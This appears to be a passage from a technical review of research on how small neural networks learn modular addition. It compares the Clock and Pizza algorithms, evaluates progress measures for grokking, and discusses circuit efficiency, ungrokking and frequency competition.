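Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the differences using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between constant and ordinary attention is 0.034 for the peaks and 0.021 for the centres of mass, although a figure caption gives 0.024 and 0.018. The distance from either kind of transformer to the side-by-side network is between 0.17 and 0.21. The difference between the two kinds of attention is much smaller but still statistically significant.

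These results show that attention makes little difference to where neurons peak. They don't show how much multiplication attention does, because a neuron's peak is insensitive to products. Write A for w_k a + φ and B for w_k b + φ, and consider a neuron with pre-activation

cos A + cos B + C · cos(A + B).

The last term is the Clock term. For any positive C, all three terms are largest when A and B are zero, so the peak stays on the line a = b even if the Clock term dominates. The centre of mass has a similar weakness. The team assume simple neurons when they read phases from peaks, so they can't use this comparison to test that assumption.

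### Holes, loops and the two older metrics

The same paper compares the shapes by topology, which describes features such as holes and ignores size and distance. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. The team computed them for 100 seeds of each architecture with one, two and three layers.

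In the first layer, the adding network and both kinds of transformer mostly gave a disc, and the side-by-side network gave a torus. From the second layer on, the first three gave a disc or a circle, and the side-by-side network gave a circle. The software also classified some logits as discs, but in every such case the team checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

The first-layer result counts against a textbook Clock in these networks, because a textbook Clock would have produced a circle in that layer. Topology is the wrong tool for the logits, because the Clock and Pizza formulas differ in the height of a wave, which is the distance of a point from the centre. A ring whose points vary in distance from the centre has the same Betti numbers as a perfect circle.

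Zhong and colleagues used gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance to tell the two algorithms apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed both metrics for their own networks, using all 59³ combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. The adding and side-by-side networks are at opposite extremes on these metrics. Transformers with constant attention are closer to the adding network, and those with ordinary attention are scattered between the extremes. Neither metric always separates the two kinds of attention.

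The table compares the statistical distances for these metrics with those for the neuron peaks. Distances in different columns are not on the same scale.

| Pair of architectures | Neuron peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
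| Constant attention and side by side | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Adding and side by side | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close to each other under all metrics. This conclusion fits the results for the peaks and, less well, for distance irrelevance. It does not fit the result for gradient symmetricity, where the distance is 0.775 and they label the difference "very strong" in their table.

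A large distance can also come from a small but consistent difference. Every adding network has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so even slightly lower values are easy to distinguish. The 0.775 therefore means that the metric usually separates the two kinds of attention, but it doesn't measure how much their computations differ.

The team argue that both metrics only detect whether neurons have equal phases for a and b. This would explain why the side-by-side network, which can't perform any multiplication before its neurons, scores as the most extreme Clock. It would also make the difference between Clock and Pizza one of degree. Zhong and colleagues had already seen a gradual change when they varied the attention rate.

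### The original transformer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast their simple neurons with those of Nanda and colleagues, who fitted most neurons with products of waves as well as single waves. Both fits can be right, because Nanda and colleagues fitted activations, while the later papers fit pre-activations. The 2023 formula would also fit a simple neuron's activation well.

Published figures for p = 113 allow a stricter test, which is not in any of these papers. Let A = w_k a + φ and B = w_k b + ψ. A simple neuron's pre-activation, cos A + cos B, doesn't change if the sign of A or B is reversed, so its activation doesn't change either. The activation can therefore contain only one of the four products at frequency k, cos A cos B, which equals ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B). This means the activation must contain equally large waves in a + b and a − b, even if the neuron has a bias or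 gives one of the numbers more weight.

The 2022 post by Nanda and Lieberum gives a full formula for only one neuron, and that neuron fails this test. Its wave in a + b is about 43 high, and its wave in a − b is 14 high. The four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained modulo 113 also fail on average. Waves in a + b explain 16.8 per cent of the variance in their neurons. If they passed, waves in a − b would explain another 16.8 per cent. But waves in a, b and a + b together explain 92.1 per cent, which leaves only 7.9 per cent for everything else, including waves in a − b.

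Some of the multiplication in these transformers therefore seems to happen in attention, before the ReLU. Nanda and colleagues had described this for two of the mainline model's five frequencies. The neuron in the 2022 post works at a third frequency, 42, where they expected the products from two heads to cancel, but the cancellation may be incomplete.

In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a similar result for transformers with ordinary attention, where some first-layer neurons combine single waves with a wave in a + b. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, so the disagreement is partly about how much multiplication attention has to do before a network counts as a Clock.

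Differences in training may explain why attention matters less in the new networks. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, with a weight decay of 1. The 2025 papers mostly used 90 per cent, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their transformers with weight decays of 0.000025 and 0.000001. When McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies at p = 113, they trained on 6,780 pairs, or 53 per cent. With so much data, the original transformer generalised immediately or nearly so. The new experiments were not designed to produce grokking.

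The weight decays are not directly comparable because the original team used AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, while the later papers used Adam with a penalty that enters the gradient. Sager and colleagues note that Adam rescales such a penalty together with the gradient, so it acts more strongly on weights with small gradients. The difference in their effect is therefore smaller than the nominal gap of 40,000 to one million times.

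Training differences also can't explain the disc in Model B, which Zhong and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 2. The most useful next experiment would be to fit simple neurons to the pre-activations of the mainline model, whose weights are public.

### What counts as the same algorithm

Much of the dispute depends on the level at which one describes a network. McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm as a strategy of the whole network. They compare it to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, a network can compute its features with "very different pizza or clock circuits" and still follow the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for the steps that combine two points on one circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore keep the distinction between Clock and Pizza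 but place it at a lower level.

An appendix to that paper refers to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level how it solves it, and the implementational level how the physical system carries out the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues place their theorem at the computational level. By Marr's definitions, two systems can agree at that level and still use different algorithms.

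The second paper, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, makes a stronger claim. In a short version of it, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that Clock and Pizza circuits are "topologically and geometrically equivalent" and therefore equivalent representations. This claim is about the circuits themselves, so it does contradict Zhong and colleagues. But the evidence for it is mainly about what enters the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues classified networks by their logits and gradients, and these two kinds of evidence sort networks differently.

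| Network | What enters the first neurons | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, constant attention | Disc | Pizza formula explains over 99% for each main circle |
| Yip and colleagues' main network, constant attention | Disc, plus a weaker wave at twice the frequency | Clock formula explains 98%, Pizza formula 86% |
| Model B, ordinary attention | Disc | With one circle left, no dependence on a − b |
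| Gromov's formula, no attention | Torus | Clock formula |
| Mainline model, ordinary attention | Single waves and some products | Clock formula explains 95% |

The second row is the best evidence for the unifying view. If a modest second wave can move a network from one class to the other, Clock and Pizza are two ends of a range. The table also weakens the claim of equivalence, because a disc in the first layer can lead to either kind of logits.

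Researchers outside the group still treat the two as different. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists adding angles, the Pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as three algorithms that models use. Sager and colleagues also treat the Pizza as separate, and point out that the formulas overlap in both directions, since the Pizza's waves explain 81 per cent of the variance in artificial Clock logits. Their networks have a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and learning rule, above the 0.85 of Model B.

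Those networks have separate input weights for the two numbers, like the side-by-side network, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found to differ from the rest. The high scores of those networks therefore don't show whether transformers with ordinary attention are Clocks.

The choice of level matters in practice. A researcher can ignore the difference between Clock and Pizza when predicting how many frequencies a new network will use, but not when predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong. With only one circle left, Model A's errors depended on a − b and Model B's did not.

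## The progress measures and whether they reproduce

Nanda and colleagues also used the finished network's frequencies to analyze its earlier training. They took the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before the jump in accuracy and is causally linked to it, from Barak and colleagues' (2022) work on parity problems. They proposed two such measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, and also tracked two simpler quantities.

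A good progress measure should have a curve that other people can reproduce when they train the network. Researchers should be able to compute it during training, before they know which frequencies the finished network will use. It should predict when grokking will occur, and it should still make sense if the network uses the Pizza algorithm or doesn't use clear circles.

### Computing the four quantities

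Both losses start from the logits. The program runs all 12,769 pairs through a snapshot of the network, which gives each candidate answer a 113 × 113 table of logits, and applies the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each table. For restricted loss, it keeps the constant and the twenty products that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. It sets the other 12,748 coefficients to zero, inverts the transform to get logits again, and computes the loss. This measures how well the network would do using only its Fourier circuit.

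To compute excluded loss, the program removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else and measures the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should spread over the whole spectrum, so removing five frequencies should barely affect them. A network that gets its training answers from the Fourier circuit will no longer produce them. Excluded loss should therefore rise as the network comes to rely on the circuit, even while the ordinary training loss stays flat.

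The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the strength of a weight matrix is spread across the frequencies. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong, and 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91, if five are equally strong and the rest are absent. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding and for W_L, the matrix that maps neurons to logits. The last quantity is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights.

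### The curves in the original runs

In the mainline model, excluded loss falls with the training loss for the first 1,400 epochs, while restricted loss stays high. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses barely change, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall and the squared weights shrink. The test loss drops between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when excluded loss levels off and restricted loss keeps falling. The Gini coefficients also rise mostly in this last period, so they are a much later sign of the drop in test loss than excluded and restricted loss are. Nanda and colleagues based their three phases of grokking on these curves.

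The four networks trained with other seeds show the same pattern. Restricted loss again falls before test loss, and the Gini coefficients follow the same course. However, the plots for these seeds leave out excluded loss, which the paper shows for two further networks. In a two-layer transformer, excluded loss changes fairly smoothly before grokking. In a network trained without weight decay, it never rises and the network never groks. This second network is a useful control because it shows that continued training alone doesn't make excluded loss rise.

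### Curves from other teams

There is little independent evidence for these particular curves. Apart from the original authors' walkthrough, only the model card *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* claims to match them, and it gives no values.

The general idea that structure forms before accuracy jumps has better support. 575-lab's first clean circle appeared less than halfway to the jump, although the other three appeared close to it. The fall in the weights also recurred in 16 networks that Lin and Wang (2026) trained modulo 67 for *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, using the design of Pearce and colleagues with a factored matrix. They report that the weights shrink before generalisation becomes visible on this task.

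### Computing the measures during training

Researchers need the key frequencies to calculate restricted loss, and they identify those from the trained network, so they can plot the loss only after training. Keeping the waves in a + b at all 56 frequencies would not solve this, because it amounts to averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum, including training pairs.

Suppose a network has only memorised its training data. The right answer's logit leads by 20 on the 30 per cent of pairs it trained on, and its errors elsewhere are random. After averaging, the right answer leads by about 6 on every pair, including unseen ones. The restricted loss would then be about 0.25, as if the network had nearly generalised. If only five frequencies are kept, the loss is about 4.2, close to the 4.7 for guessing. So restricted loss works only because it discards most frequencies, and whoever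 computes it has to know which ones to keep.

Excluded loss is easier to adapt. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest of the 56 losses. They say the resulting curves are broadly similar but do not show them. This version would work for a network that uses a handful of frequencies, but in a plain network that uses all of them about equally, removing any one would barely raise the loss.

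The Gini coefficient and the squared weights need no list of frequencies.

### Pizza networks and other solutions

Both losses would behave much the same for a Pizza as for a Clock. A Pizza's waves in a + b are enough to pick the right answer, so restricted loss would fall. The rest of the output raises the right answer's score for some pairs and lowers it for others, so excluded loss would rise. The two measures can therefore track the growth of either algorithm, but they can't tell the two apart. The same is true of the Gini coefficient of the embedding, since both algorithms rely on a few circles.

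The Gini coefficient fails in a different case. Among the extra networks in the 2023 appendix, those trained with weight decay have embedding coefficients between 0.55 and 0.80. The six trained with dropout have coefficients between 0.19 and 0.26, although all of them classify at least about 99.6 per cent of test pairs correctly. A low value therefore doesn't mean a network has failed to generalise. The coefficient would also stay low in plain networks that use every frequency, even though each of their neurons uses only one. Gromov's inverse participation ratio avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for each neuron.

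### Fourier measures for other operations

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, by Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, introduces two measures meant to work for subtraction, multiplication and polynomials as well as addition. Both start from the Fourier transform of a weight matrix, which gives each frequency k a cosine part of size C_k and a sine part of size S_k.

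Fourier Frequency Density is the share of these parts that exceed half the size of the largest part of their kind. With p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so a matrix with five equally strong circles and nothing else has a density of 5/48, or about 0.10. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio is the average over all frequencies of

min(C_k / S_k, S_k / C_k).

It equals 1 if cosines and sines are equally strong at every frequency and approaches 0 if one kind dominates.

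Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers modulo 97, mostly on 30 per cent of the pairs, and averaged the results over three seeds. The density of the embedding falls and the ratio stays high for addition and subtraction, while for multiplication the density stays at 1 and the ratio falls. Both fall for ab + b, which combines addition and multiplication. For a² + ab + b², the density never changes and the network doesn't generalise.

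These measures don't require the key frequencies, but a researcher has to find out which of the two responds to a given operation. They also give little warning, since in the elementary operations the curve bends at almost the same point where accuracy levels off.

For multiplication, the density misses the few frequencies that *The Discrete-Log Clock* later found by sorting the numbers by exponent. When the numbers are in their usual order, a single circle over the exponents spreads equally over every nonzero frequency, by a standard number theory result on Gauss sums. The density therefore stays at its maximum even though the network is organised around a few circles.

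Furuta and colleagues also applied restricted loss and single-frequency ablations to subtraction and found that the network depends slightly on frequencies outside the main ones. Because their transformers have attention, they assumed that the models use the trigonometric identities and therefore did not test for the Pizza algorithm.

### The Fourier fraction

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the hidden neurons instead of the weights or logits. They record each neuron's activation for all p² pairs, subtract its mean, and ask how much of the remaining variation depends only on a + b. To find out, they replace each activation with its average over all pairs that have the same sum. The Fourier fraction is

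(sum of squares after this averaging) / (sum of squares before it),

added up over all neurons. It needs no key frequencies and does not assume that the network uses circles. It only requires knowing which pairs have the same sum.

Even an ideal network has a fraction well below 1. When a neuron in Gromov's quadratic network squares cos A + cos B, the resulting waves in 2A and 2B are half as high as those in A + B and A − B. A wave's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its height, so the four waves contribute in the ratio ¼, ¼, 1 and 1, and the wave in a + b accounts for 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of the variance. The paper gives the same value for the maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues.

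In the main experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 plain ReLU networks with p = 31 and 512 neurons on 80 per cent of the pairs. They replaced AdamW with a rule that gives each weight matrix an update of fixed length, apart from weight decay, so the weights keep moving even when the gradient is small. They chose a window from update 4,500 to 12,000 before drawing the 20 seeds. In this window, every network kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 per cent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.115.

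That low final value is what simple neurons should produce. For a neuron that computes ReLU(cos A + cos B), direct calculation gives a fraction of 0.114. Single waves in a and b account for about 74 per cent of the variance, and functions of a − b account for as much as functions of a + b. The result is the same whatever the neuron's phases, so the fraction can't be used to tell whether a simple neuron belongs to a Pizza network or to one like Gromov's.

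The level of the fraction means little without such a reference value. In one of the paper's two theorems, held-out accuracy comes close to 100 per cent while the fraction stays of order 1/p. The fraction's growth is more informative, and this growth also appears in deeper networks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 160 networks, 40 at each depth from two to five hidden layers. Of these, 151 met a criterion that included perfect training accuracy, near-perfect held-out accuracy and a rise of at least 0.02 in the fraction while the loss was near its peak.

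### Measures that need no knowledge of the mechanism

The same paper includes a measure that doesn't use Fourier analysis. At each snapshot, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fit a new output layer to the hidden activations on the training pairs and test it on the held-out pairs, without ever putting it into the network. If the new layer does well, the neurons already carry the information needed for unseen sums, even if the network's own output layer doesn't yet use it.

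In the 20 plain networks, the refitted layer reached 90 per cent accuracy by update 6,500, while the networks themselves took until updates 9,631 to 11,665. In all 30 transformer runs, however, the refitted layer reached 50 per cent accuracy later than the network did, typically by 500 to 1,200 updates. For transformers, the team's criterion instead used a version with a Fourier filter, which again relies on knowledge of the task.

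*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses an entropy that is low when a few directions carry most of a network's representation. Before grokking, its correlation with a measure of Fourier structure averaged −0.82 across five seeds, so it tracked much the same change without needing a Fourier basis. But entropy also fell in a network without attention that did not grok, and whose Fourier measure ended at only about 0.05. Low entropy therefore indicates a concentrated representation, which may not be a useful one.

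*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures the O-information of groups of neurons. O-information is positive when the neurons in a group mostly repeat one another and negative when they mostly carry information jointly that none carries alone. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which frequencies or algorithm the network uses, but it does require searching through many combinations of neurons.

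The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. Roughly, the coefficient is lower when the weights can move in more directions without raising the loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive formulas for the coefficient in shallow quadratic networks. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient.

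For other networks, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near a snapshot. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this procedure for a small network that adds modulo 53, with 500 samples in two chains, one random seed, and a grid search beforehand to choose the sampling settings. This is far more work than summing squared weights, and the choice of settings adds a source of error.

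The table compares the main measures on three of the demands. The entries for Pizzas are mostly inferences from the formulas.

| Measure | Other teams' runs on modular addition | Needs the final frequencies? | Pizzas and other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | One model card, no values | Yes | Works for a Pizza, but not if the network uses every frequency |
| Excluded loss | One model card, no values | Not in the footnote's version | Works for a Pizza; the footnote's version needs a few strong frequencies |
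| Gini coefficient | Sparse final spectra, but no matching curves | No | Works for a Pizza, but stays low with dropout |
| Sum of squared weights | Falls early in Lin and Wang's account | No | Works for any neural network |
| Fourier Frequency Density | Original team only | No | Works for a Pizza, but not if the network uses every frequency |
| Fourier fraction | Original team only | No | Works for any network with hidden neurons |
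| Refitted output layer | Original team only | No | Works for any network with hidden neurons, but lags in transformers |
| Local learning coefficient | Few seeds | No | Works for any neural network, with tuning |

### Predicting when a network will grok

No measure in the table has been shown to predict when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't do this. All five of their runs finish memorising at around epoch 1,400 but grok at different times, so the end of memorisation doesn't indicate when grokking will follow.

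A measure can change long before grokking and still have no predictive value. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows this with a measure of agreement between neurons. Sivasankar averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same answer and finds the strongest frequency in the result, or its equivalent for other groups. The measure is the largest share of neurons that have the same strongest frequency. Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers on nine tasks, with 20 seeds per task. Two of the tasks are addition modulo 20 and modulo 72 with the numbers relabelled.

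Of the 180 networks, 179 grokked, all after memorising their training pairs. On average, memorisation preceded grokking by more than the agreement between neurons did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore precede grokking, whether or not it is related to the circuit.

The time at which the neurons came to agree was also a poor predictor of the time of grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across the tasks. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two events varied more from seed to seed than the grokking time itself, so adding the average gap to the time of agreement would give a worse forecast than always guessing the average grokking time. An earlier version of the paper claimed that, on modular addition, agreement was the earliest available predictor of circuit formation. Sivasankar has withdrawn that claim.

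Lin and Wang compared several measures on the same runs, but on a different task. Their networks decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity, so the correct answers form a checkerboard in the table of pairs. In four runs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, although the wait for generalisation lasted at least 5,000 epochs. Excluded loss kept falling and rose again only near generalisation. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer appeared only around generalisation. The long advance signal in the 2023 curves may therefore be specific to certain tasks. Lin and Wang did not compute these measures for their modular addition networks.

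They tested a probe of their own on those networks. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the wait for generalisation, the size and direction of the change had no consistent effect. Later, but still before test accuracy moved, larger increases brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. This pattern appeared across 16 seeds, and the probe requires no knowledge of frequencies. It can't serve as a forecast because the effect of each change is known only after the altered network has generalised. The 16 networks required 68,320 of these altered training runs.

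Progress measures can also give false alarms. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a transformer to add modulo 97 on half of the pairs. It grokked with a random split, but none of ten runs grokked when they always put (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split. Some frequencies in W_L still grew stronger than others, although much less than in a network that had grokked. They conclude that the Fourier spectrum is a misleading sign of progress here. They looked at the spectrum rather than at restricted or excluded loss, so their criticism applies most directly to measures of sparsity.

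Sivasankar argues that a real forecast would have to track the decay of the memorised solution as well as the growth of the general one, and that researchers should judge it by its errors on new runs. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tries to derive the length of the delay theoretically, from how long training with weight decay takes to move the network to a solution with smaller weights. It does not analyse the circuit.

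## The three-phase explanation of grokking under test

Nanda and colleagues used their progress measures to explain why the mainline model grokked. The model memorises its training pairs until epoch 1,400, and does not yet use the key frequencies it later relies on. They call the next 8,000 epochs circuit formation, because the network gradually builds the Fourier circuit while its training and test losses stay flat. In the last phase, cleanup, the network discards the memorised answers, and the test loss drops between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

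According to the three-phase explanation, weight decay drives both circuit formation and cleanup, since the squared weights fall in both phases, and the circuit exists well before test accuracy jumps. Later work has examined whether grokking needs weight decay, why a network that has memorised the answers would stop relying on memorisation, and whether the Fourier structure appears after memorisation.

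### The original evidence on weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' control run without weight decay never grokked. They also tried weight decays of 0.3 and 3, and report that less weight decay makes grokking slower. Their figures show the opposite, with grokking taking about 3,000 epochs at 0.3 and 20,000 at 3. They probably swapped the two numbers, because they repeat the claim in the caption to their loss curves.

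Even in the original experiments, dropout could replace weight decay. All three seeds grokked with dropout at 20 or 50 per cent, but none did with an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the Fourier algorithm needs a computation spread over many neurons. Weight decay and dropout encourage this, while an ℓ₁ penalty discourages it.

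These comparisons change the regularisation for a whole training run, so they can't show when it matters. Lin and Wang tested the timing more directly by changing weight decay briefly, which had a consistent effect only later in the plateau. This supports a role for weight decay late in the plateau but gives little support for one at the start, though the test used plain networks rather than transformers.

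Circuit formation and cleanup are also less sharply divided than their names suggest. Restricted loss, which measures how the network would perform with the memorised part removed, keeps falling after epoch 9,400, so the circuit is not finished by then. Its curve also bends at about the time the test loss starts to drop. The jump therefore seems to come from both the strengthening of the circuit and the fading of memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues suggest in an appendix that such an acceleration occurs because each part of a circuit is of little use while the other parts are rough, so improving one part strengthens the gradient for the rest.

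### Why a network gives up its memorised answers

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason for the switch. Its five authors, all at Google DeepMind, did not work on the original paper. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights this requires. Moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one therefore lowers the combined loss and penalty, even though both circuits give the right answers on the training pairs.

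This produces a delay only if the network learns the efficient circuit more slowly. The team tested the argument in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct everywhere and another that was correct only on the training data. Training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. When the general table was more efficient but its influence grew more slowly, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the influence of both tables grew at the same speed, the delay disappeared. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

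According to the theory, a circuit that adds correctly needs no change when the training set grows, while a memorising circuit must store each new pair. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They obtained pure memorisers by giving the training pairs random labels, and pure adders by training on large parts of the addition table. For a given logit size, the memorisers needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the adders did not.

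They accepted a network as a pure adder only if the waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)) made up more than 95 per cent of the size of its logits. An exact Pizza would fail, since those waves make up only about 90 per cent (the square root of the 81 per cent of variance calculated earlier). But the test allows all 56 frequencies, so passing it confirms the form of the output without showing that the network uses only a small set of circles.

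### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If memorising becomes more efficient as the training set shrinks, there should be a critical size below which it is more efficient than generalising. A network that has grokked should then stop generalising if it continues training on a small enough subset. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which they call ungrokking. They first trained networks on the full table and then on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. Test accuracy stayed high on the larger subsets and fell close to zero on the smallest, while training accuracy remained perfect.

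The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where the drop occurred. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay penalises both circuits at the same rate. The result also shows that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, whether or not it generalises. With little data, that solution is memorisation. Ungrokking also occurred on several other tasks, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

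Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might keep a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues call the result semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but stops well short of 100 per cent. Their theory allows this outcome but does not require it. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended in this state. In the example they highlight, test accuracy levelled off at 83 per cent.

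Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One, trained on 12 per cent of the table, reached 55 per cent accuracy after 8 million epochs and 100 per cent after 18 million. Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on 10 and 20 per cent of the table for only 40,000 epochs, so the networks that failed to generalise may have done so with more training.

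Varma and colleagues conclude that the theory's single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. In ungrokking, networks fell to about 70 per cent accuracy when training continued on 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that accuracy.

They also tried to track the two circuits within one network by splitting its logits. They attributed the part that lies in the waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)) to the general circuit and the rest to memorisation. The team acknowledge that this split is biased towards the general circuit. Like a restricted loss that keeps all 56 frequencies, it averages over every pair and so counts part of the memorised logits as general. Their main results on efficiency and ungrokking don't depend on the split, so the bias mostly affects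 the plots of individual training runs.

### How frequencies compete

Efficiency explains why a network would keep a Fourier circuit but not how training finds one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by a team at Yale, follows a single neuron of a plain quadratic network from small random weights. At the start, its input and output weights contain every frequency. Let α be the height of the input wave at one frequency, β the height of the output wave, and D the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, these quantities change at approximately the following rates:

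dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

Each frequency grows independently, because no other frequency appears in its equations. Both waves grow faster when they are already high and when D is close to zero, and their growth helps close the phase gap. If two frequencies start at equal heights with gaps of 20 and 80 degrees, the first initially grows about 5.4 times as fast (cos 20° divided by cos 80°). Its lead widens because its growth rate rises with its height. The Yale team proves that when all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest phase gap comes to dominate the neuron with high probability.

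This competition does not involve weight decay. The proofs assume training on the complete addition table, so there are no unseen pairs and no grokking. The team studied the stages of grokking by experiment instead, training a network with 512 ReLU neurons on 75 per cent of the pairs for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2.

In that experiment, the single-frequency pattern had begun to form by the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200, with noise at other frequencies. The network already got about 70 per cent of the test pairs right, because it gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), and the training set contained the mirror image of most of those pairs. It got all the remaining test pairs wrong. The gradient then continued to strengthen the leading frequencies while weight decay pruned the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000 the gradient was weak, and weight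 decay alone slowly removed what remained.

The next table sets this course beside the mainline model and a run that Varma and colleagues plotted in detail.

| Network | Training pairs fitted | Test loss starts its late fall | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainline transformer | By epoch 1,400 | Epoch 9,400 | Falls from epoch 1,400 |
| Varma and colleagues' example | By step 200 | Step 3,500 | Falls from about step 200 |
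| Yale team's plain network | By about step 2,200 | Soon after memorisation | Grows until about step 10,000, then falls |

The results from the two transformers agree well. In the plain network, the weights were still growing while the test loss dropped, so a fall in their total size can't have triggered generalisation there. Weight decay could still have mattered by slowing the growth of unneeded frequencies.

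The early Fourier pattern also conflicts with the view that memorisation strictly precedes circuit formation. Swaroop found stronger evidence of early structure in plain ReLU networks trained on data with many wrong labels, which scored 0.40 per cent on the task. Swaroop read the phases from their weights and built idealised networks with clean waves at those phases, which scored 95.8 per cent. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present. The trained weights supplied the relationship between the phases, in which the output phase is the sum of the input phases. The rebuilding also contributed to the higher score, since random phases with this relationship work nearly as well in a wide enough network.

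### Why the gradient favours Fourier waves

The Yale team analyse the weights in terms of waves from the outset. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, by a group mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examines why training singles out waves, starting with the data. When the first number is 3, the correct answers can be marked in a table with a row for each second number, b, and a column for each answer. Each mark is three places to the right of the diagonal, wrapping round at the edge. Every other first number gives the same pattern with a different shift.

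When the weights are small, tables like these determine the main part of the gradient. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so none of the tables mixes frequencies. Only single-frequency waves have this property for every shift. The gradient therefore acts on each frequency independently, which leads to the competition the Yale team describes.

Weight decay sets an entry threshold in this account. Take one frequency in one neuron, and suppose that its waves for a, b and the answer all have height r and matching phases. The group's equations then reduce to

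dr/dt = C · r² − λ · r,

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the data and the activation function. The wave grows only if r is greater than λ/C, and otherwise dies out. A higher weight decay lets fewer waves through.

The group trained 2,000-neuron networks modulo 113 on 80 per cent of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks learned all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and scored zero on the test pairs. With weight decay of 0.0001, they generalised but still remembered the wrong labels. At 0.0005 they generalised and forgot the wrong labels, and at 0.001 they could not learn. The result at 0.0001 casts doubt on the idea that a network has to clean up its memorised answers before it can generalise.

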